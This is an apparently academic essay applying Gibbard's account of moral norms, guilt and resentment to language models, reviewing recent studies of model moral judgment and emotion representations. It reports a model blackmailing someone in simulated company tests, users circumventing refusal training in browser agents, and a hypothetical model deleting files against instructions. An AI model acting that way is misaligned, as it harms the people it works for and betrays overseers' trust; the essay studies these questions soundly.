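The neighbour judges that the man was wrong to stay at home. She accepts a norm that requires him to feel guilty and permits her to resent him, and on most days she would be at least a little indignant. If she kept a friend waiting so that she could watch a television programme, the same norm would require her to feel guilty, and she probably would. The first three premises of the argument apply to her, but the last is false of her.

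A person without guilt may still feel resentment. Suppose the brother has never felt guilty but is furious whenever anyone lets him down. Like many hypocrites, he accepts the norm only in part, though he may sincerely think that the man who stayed at home ought to feel guilty. When he breaks a promise himself, he can sincerely say "I was wrong," meaning that he violated a standard he upholds. But if he never tends to feel guilty, and would not care that he felt nothing, the norm for guilt does not influence him in his own case, where it most concerns him.

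Whether the brother is to blame for his wrong acts depends on what counts as a normal frame of mind. If it includes the capacity for guilt, he is never in one, and Gibbard's definition seems to excuse him for everything, as it excuses the man on the medicine for one morning. If it requires only that he knows what he is doing and can control himself, he is to blame like anyone else. The second reading is more plausible, because he understands perfectly well what he owes to other people, and it would be strange if lifelong indifference excused everything he did.

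The unfeeling adviser can't feel guilt or resentment, but it lives among people who do. It can learn from them what guilt is, use their word for it and accept norms for when their guilt and resentment are apt. When the man's friend complains, the adviser can side with the friend, and when the man asks what to do, it can tell him to apologise. On a strict reading of Gibbard, norms for feelings must be able to govern the judge's own feelings, so the adviser still makes no moral judgment. On the looser reading, which the case of the fearless military judge supports, the adviser judges that the man acted wrongly.

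After breaking a promise, the adviser can reach the same verdict about itself by imagining a human in its place. It can then make amends "in some other way than by feeling or pretending to feel guilt", as Harman expects of good people who have no disposition to feel guilty. The friend will learn less from its apology than from a human's, because the adviser has no painful feeling to express. He may have to judge the apology by whether the adviser turns up for the next appointment.

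Suppose the adviser had never left its own planet, where nobody feels guilt or resentment. One of its companions promises to take another to a doctor but stays home to do a puzzle instead. If its people are like the society that relies on prevention, the adviser may say that the companion ought to have gone and try to make sure he goes next time. Björnsson and McPherson would be inclined to translate the adviser's word for what the companion did as "wrong". Gibbard would have more reason to translate it as "not the thing to do", because a being that has never encountered guilt or resentment can't accept norms for them, even for somebody else.

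Kurth quotes Gibbard's remark that discussion of how to live depends on people having "sufficiently congruent reactions", and that reactions may be congruent in some areas and not in others. If humans arrived, they and their hosts might agree that promises matter and argue usefully about which ones to keep. They would make less progress on whether the companion ought to feel guilty. An adviser that had come back from working in a human hospital could explain the question to the others and give its own answer, but the others would have to learn about human beings before they could agree or disagree.

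## What language models have of norm acceptance and of guilt

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on a vast amount of text to predict the next word, and then adjust using people's ratings of its answers. If we describe the man who stayed at home to watch the match, a current model will probably answer that he acted wrongly and owes his friend an apology. We could suppose that the imaginary adviser from another species opposed breaking promises and stood by its opinions, but we have to find out whether a real model does. Using Gibbard's account, we can check whether the model avows a norm, responds to argument about it, and acts on it later.

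### Avowal, argument and conduct

Someone who accepts a norm will usually avow it however we word the question. If the neighbour condemned the man for "breaking his promise" but excused him for "not doing what he had said he would do", we would doubt that she had any view about promises. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) report in *Discerning What Matters* that researchers in 2022 could reverse models' moral verdicts with simple rewordings that kept the moral content. Those models are long out of date. Kilov and colleagues asked each of six newer models the same questions five times and found each model's answers largely alike, with average similarity scores from 0.58 to 0.82, where 1 means very similar. But they repeated the questions word for word, which is a much easier test than rewording them.

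In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of models' moral abilities from 2020 to 2025. Three quarters compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, but only 41 per cent checked whether a model's verdicts stayed consistent across similar cases or repeated questions.

Gibbard also expects people to respond to argument. About a fifth of the evaluations tested something that looks similar, which Snoswell and colleagues call steerability. They tested whether a user can change a model's moral outlook through instructions alone. But a model that answers as a Kantian and then as a utilitarian when told to is doing what the anthropologist does when she explains a foreign people's rules without accepting them. A better test would give the model both good and bad arguments, because a model that gave way equally to both would be agreeing without being persuaded.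 For example, the brother might point out that the friend had a taxi waiting, or he might merely repeat that the neighbour is wrong.

Most models face a further obstacle, since governance requires discussion to affect what happens later. Unless a developer gives a model some form of memory or retrains it, nothing in one conversation affects the next, so the brother might have to repeat on Tuesday an argument he won on Monday. One could compare training to discussion, since raters reward some answers and discourage others, much as adults do with a child. The comparison is imperfect because a child can also ask why and sometimes change the adult's mind.

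A norm also can't govern anyone who fails to notice when it applies. Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments on whether language models notice morally important details. The first used twelve short stories whose important details were obvious, all taken from earlier research. Six models and some people without philosophical training identified the details that mattered and explained how much and why. They also gave an overall conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any question, and several did better. GPT-4o scored highest on identifying the important details, with an estimated 58 per cent chance of beating a human answer.

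For the second experiment, the researchers wrote twelve new stories, removed morally loaded words, and mixed the important details with irrelevant ones. The answers were judged by 586 people. Three of the six models were significantly worse than the human group at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with about a 41 per cent chance of beating a human answer. Two of those three models were also worse at weighing what mattered. The models still gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as people did. The researchers also tested professional philosophers as a higher standard, but the philosophers did no better than anyone else.

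Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, but the differences are modest, and half of the models did not do significantly worse than the human group. The researchers also chose the best of several human answers to each story, and the judges may have reacted to differences in style. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since replaced them. The experiments do show that a test can overstate how well a model applies norms if it picks out the relevant facts for the model. The neighbour, for example, may have to notice one mention of a lift to hospital in a long story about a football match.

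The evidence about conduct is less favourable to the models. Snoswell and colleagues hold that a model's understanding of moral concepts does not predict how well it acts on them. A 2024 study they cite, by Kumar and colleagues, found that people could easily get round a model's training to refuse harmful requests once the model was operating a web browser. This resembles the colleague who lectures everyone about promises and breaks his own. But a model that does wrong under pressure from a clever user may still accept a norm against it, as Gibbard thinks many of Milgram's volunteers did. The case that the model accepts the norms it avows would be weaker if they made no difference to its conduct even without such pressure.

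### The facsimile problem

In a 2026 *Nature* roadmap, Haas, Bridgers and Manzini distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, so good performance does not establish competence. They call this the facsimile problem, and recommend adversarial tests as well as tests that would confirm competence.

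The promise example can illustrate such tests. A model's training text probably contains many stories about people who let a friend down to watch sport, along with readers' angry comments, and the model might condemn the man only because his story resembles these. To test this, we could add that the friend had cancelled the appointment the night before and told him not to come. A model that responds to the promise should then excuse him, rather than go on condemning him because of the resemblance. We could also describe a broken promise in a setting where people don't usually get angry, for example when a woman agrees to water a neighbour's seedlings and then forgets.

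On Gibbard's definition, accepting a norm is a single state that leads someone both to avow the norm and to be governed by it. A model could have one set of habits for talking about morality and an unrelated set for carrying out tasks. It might then usually say and do the right things without any single state explaining both. The gap between what models say and what they do gives some reason to suspect that their habits are separate in this way.

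We shouldn't set a test for accepting a norm that no model could pass. We learn whether a child understands promises by giving her new cases and seeing what she says and does. If a model handled unfamiliar cases correctly, changed its verdicts only for good reasons, and acted on them when carrying out tasks, anyone who called all this imitation would need a further argument.

### When the emotion is in the story

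A model could have norms for acts but no guilt for a norm to govern. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, ran an experiment that might seem relevant. They took 4,678 morally disputed situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. GPT-5.1 rewrote each one twice, adding a positive emotion in one version and a negative emotion in the other. For example, a parent described "completely cutting my teenage daughter from the internet" while "feeling relief" in one version and "feeling sadness" in the other. Seven models then rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 (a clear violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable).

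The table gives the average change in rating from the original version. For the last column, Saim and Jiang left out cases where the negative emotion was remorse.

| Model | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Negative emotion, without remorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | −1.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | −0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | −0.04 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | −0.38 |
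| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | −0.47 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.37 |

Positive emotions generally raised the models' ratings of how acceptable an act was, and negative emotions lowered them. The changes were largest in the smaller models. Remorse was the main exception among the negative emotions. In situations where most people agree about the verdict, it raised Qwen-3-30B's ratings by 1.79 points on average and Llama-3.3-70B's by 0.76.

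Saim and Jiang describe GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash as nearly immune. The models' average rating changes are small, but partly because remorse raised ratings while other negative emotions lowered them. Excluding remorse roughly doubles the average fall for GPT-5.1. Individual ratings also varied more than the averages suggest, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.1 for Gemini-3-Flash.

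Saim and Jiang write that the models rated each version independently, but their prompt presented all three versions together and asked how much the added emotions changed the verdict. This may have suggested that the emotions ought to matter. Four people also rated 100 of the situations, and on average they did not treat negative emotions as a reason to condemn. All four gave higher ratings when remorse was added, as the models did.

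Even a perfect version of this experiment would not test for guilt in a model. If the man writes, "Feeling remorse, I stayed at home to watch the match," his remorse may lead the neighbour to judge him more gently, but she need not feel any remorse herself. Similarly, a change in a model's rating shows that an emotional word in the story affected its output, and a judge who feels neither guilt nor resentment could respond in the same way.

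The result may show something about how models respond to other people's guilt. On Gibbard's biological account, contrition tends to appease angry people, and the models' ratings changed as if remorse had appeased someone. But the models were rating the act, and on Gibbard's definition an act is no less wrong because the person who did it is sorry. Either the models rated the person instead of the act, or they used the word as a hint about the circumstances, for example that the man had been reluctant to stay at home.

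### Emotion concepts inside a model

To look for guilt in a model, we need to examine what happens inside it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, and found patterns of activity in its network that represent emotion concepts such as desperation and calm. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), who assess this research in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that there were 171 such patterns, and that they followed the emotional tone of a conversation and affected what the model did.

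In a simulated company, the model had an opportunity to blackmail someone and did so in 22 per cent of cases. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for "desperate" and weakened the one for "calm", the figure rose to 72 per cent, and when they did the opposite it fell to zero. Because they altered the model's internal activity rather than the story, this is much better evidence of a state with effects of its own than Saim and Jiang's ratings are. The result also bears on governance, since a model that would presumably call blackmail wrong if asked still committed it in about a fifth of the simulations before the researchers changed anything.

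Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" without claiming that the model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross think even this goes too far. They say a system with emotions must interpret its situation flexibly and reorganise how it works as a whole, though it needs neither consciousness nor a body. When a person is frightened, for example, her attention narrows and she decides faster, and these changes last for a while. In their view, the patterns in Claude only affect what the model produces, as any other feature of the context does. They would accept that a model had emotions if researchers found lasting changes of this kind across its processing.

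Their standard is reasonable, but they reach their verdict largely by pointing out that the network's structure is fixed each time it processes text. A human brain's wiring also stays much the same during a fright, while its activity changes. A language model's activity changes with the context too, including how much weight it gives to different words. Experiments would have to show whether its emotion patterns cause anything like the narrowed attention of fear. The rise in the rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent looks at least a little like a change in what the model tends to do.

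Guilt, as Goldenberg and Gross say, motivates people to repair the damage. None of the findings they discuss is about a state that arises because the model itself has done something wrong and leads it to make amends. Suppose a model deletes a user's files against instructions. We would need a state that became active because the model had deleted them. A pattern for the concept of guilt would not be enough, since it might be just as active when the model read about another program deleting files or summarised a novel about a murderer. Strengthening the required state should make the model more likely to admit the deletion and restore the files, even if nobody would otherwise notice, and weakening it should make this less likely. The state should also persist until the model had restored the files or otherwise made amends. Such a state would have much of what makes up functional guilt, though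 the model might still not feel guilt.

There is slightly more evidence about resentment. Saim and Jiang cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that language models gave emotion priority over cost when punishing people who had treated a third party unfairly. Punishing at one's own expense is typical of indignation. But a model could have learned from human examples that unfairness calls for punishment, without having any state that functions like anger.

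### What a model says about itself

A model's answer when asked whether it feels guilty is weak evidence, because we would expect it to apologise for mistakes whether or not it was in any state resembling guilt. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, notes that models sometimes say they are sorry when they make a mistake, and that modern training pushes a model to act like a character with human-like characteristics. People in the training text apologise for their mistakes, and raters probably prefer an assistant that does so too.

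A model's denial that it has feelings is equally weak evidence. If developers reward a model for saying that it has no feelings, it will learn to say so whether or not it has any. When the neighbour says she feels terrible, we have a reason to believe her, because people learn such words partly by applying them to their own states, and most of them have nobody training them to give a particular answer.

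A model's explanation of why it did something is not much better evidence. Brophy (2025) points out in *Black Box Deployed* that models often construct their explanations after the decision, so an explanation may not reflect the process that led to the answer. A model's report about itself would be stronger evidence if researchers altered an internal state, without changing the text, and the report changed to match.

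Díaz and Blatter, in *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions*, suggest focusing less on whether an expression is genuine and more on what comes with it. If a robot is programmed to frown and then attack, people have reason to back off when it frowns, whether or not it is angry. Similarly, expressing guilt is a way of asking for forgiveness, and a user has more reason to respond to a model's apology if the model then repairs the damage. This is sensible advice for the user, but a programmer could make a model apologise and restore deleted files by following a fixed rule, so this behaviour wouldn't show that the model feels guilt.

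### Whose attitudes a model expresses

In *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, Dogkas proposes "mechanical expressivism", an expressivist account of models' moral language on which models have no moral beliefs, feelings or commitments of their own. On this account, a model that calls the man's conduct wrong expresses a statistical average of the human attitudes in its training text.

Dogkas uses two well-known arguments to support the claim that models have no attitudes. The philosopher John Searle imagined following rules for manipulating Chinese characters so well that he seemed to know Chinese, although he understood none of it. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which combine words by probability, without reference to meaning. Neither argument is based on a test of whether a model has attitudes. Both are about understanding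 in general, so if they succeed, a model understands "friend" and "hospital" no better than it understands "wrong".

The proposal also depends on the kind of expressivism it starts from. Dogkas relies on Ayer, who held that a moral judgment expresses a feeling. If attitudes must be felt and models feel nothing, models have no attitudes. But on Gibbard's view, a lack of feeling would not by itself show that a model accepts no norms for acts.

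The origin of a model's attitudes also doesn't show that they are not its own. The neighbour learned from her parents and teachers to condemn broken promises, and her opinion may be close to the average for her town. We think it is hers because she would defend it against the brother and would feel bound by it herself. The strongest evidence for Dogkas's conclusion is that models do not reliably stand by their verdicts or act on them. This supports a weaker claim than Dogkas makes, and it might not hold for better models.

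In the doctoral thesis *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, Fu (2023) takes nearly the opposite position, arguing that the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT could engage in moral cognition although it had neither emotions nor agency. Fu takes the standard for moral cognition from the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, who describe two mechanisms. One detects signs of a norm in the environment and infers what the norm requires. The other stores the norm, detects when it applies, and motivates the person to comply or to punish and blame others who don't. When Fu told ChatGPT about committing plagiarism, it answered that this was wrong and recommended retracting the paper and apologising.

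Fu also compares two versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had described. The early version recognised that a request was violent but answered it anyway, while the released version refused and explained that killing harms others. Further training with human feedback had changed the model's behaviour, which is a problem for the idea that a model simply expresses the average of its training text. Dogkas can reply that the feedback only replaced one majority opinion with another.

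Fu's examples are of historical interest, but a few conversations with a model from 2023 prove little. Blaming a user for plagiarism looks somewhat like enforcing a norm, but it doesn't show that the model would comply with the norm itself. Fu makes a similar objection elsewhere in the thesis to experiments on how people learn rules, saying that participants could identify which rule a group followed without adopting it, much as if they were sorting objects into classes. ChatGPT could likewise identify a norm without adopting it.

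Brophy avoids the issue by asking only whether a system behaves well enough for people to use it. He assumes that language models have no moral understanding, and proposes ten functional criteria for judging them. These include normative integrity (keeping to the same values across situations), corrigibility (how well people can correct the system when it goes wrong), sensitivity to context, and resistance to manipulation. None of the criteria requires emotion. Brophy answers the objection that this is moral fakery by saying he would accept an actor who merely played a virtuous person, provided the actor reliably did what a virtuous person would do. He adds that people also often invent their reasons afterwards.

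Several of these criteria overlap with Gibbard's. A system with normative integrity would avow the same norms in different words and act on them. But Brophy accepts what he calls "sound confabulation", a good justification that played no part in producing the decision, whereas Gibbard requires a single state to produce both what a judge avows and what she does. Corrigibility also includes retraining, which changes a model's norms without persuading it of anything. So a system could meet all of Brophy's criteria and still not accept a norm in Gibbard's sense.

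Snoswell and colleagues say morality concerns what one ought to do, such that failing to do it could justify guilt or blame. This is close to Gibbard's definition, but when they apply it to language models, they assign the guilt or blame to the user or the developer. If a model promised to book the friend's taxi and didn't, guilt might be apt for the people who released it without checking that it made the bookings it promised. The model could perhaps accept that norm, as the adviser could accept norms about human feelings, but it would then be judging its own failure by a norm under which somebody else should feel guilty.
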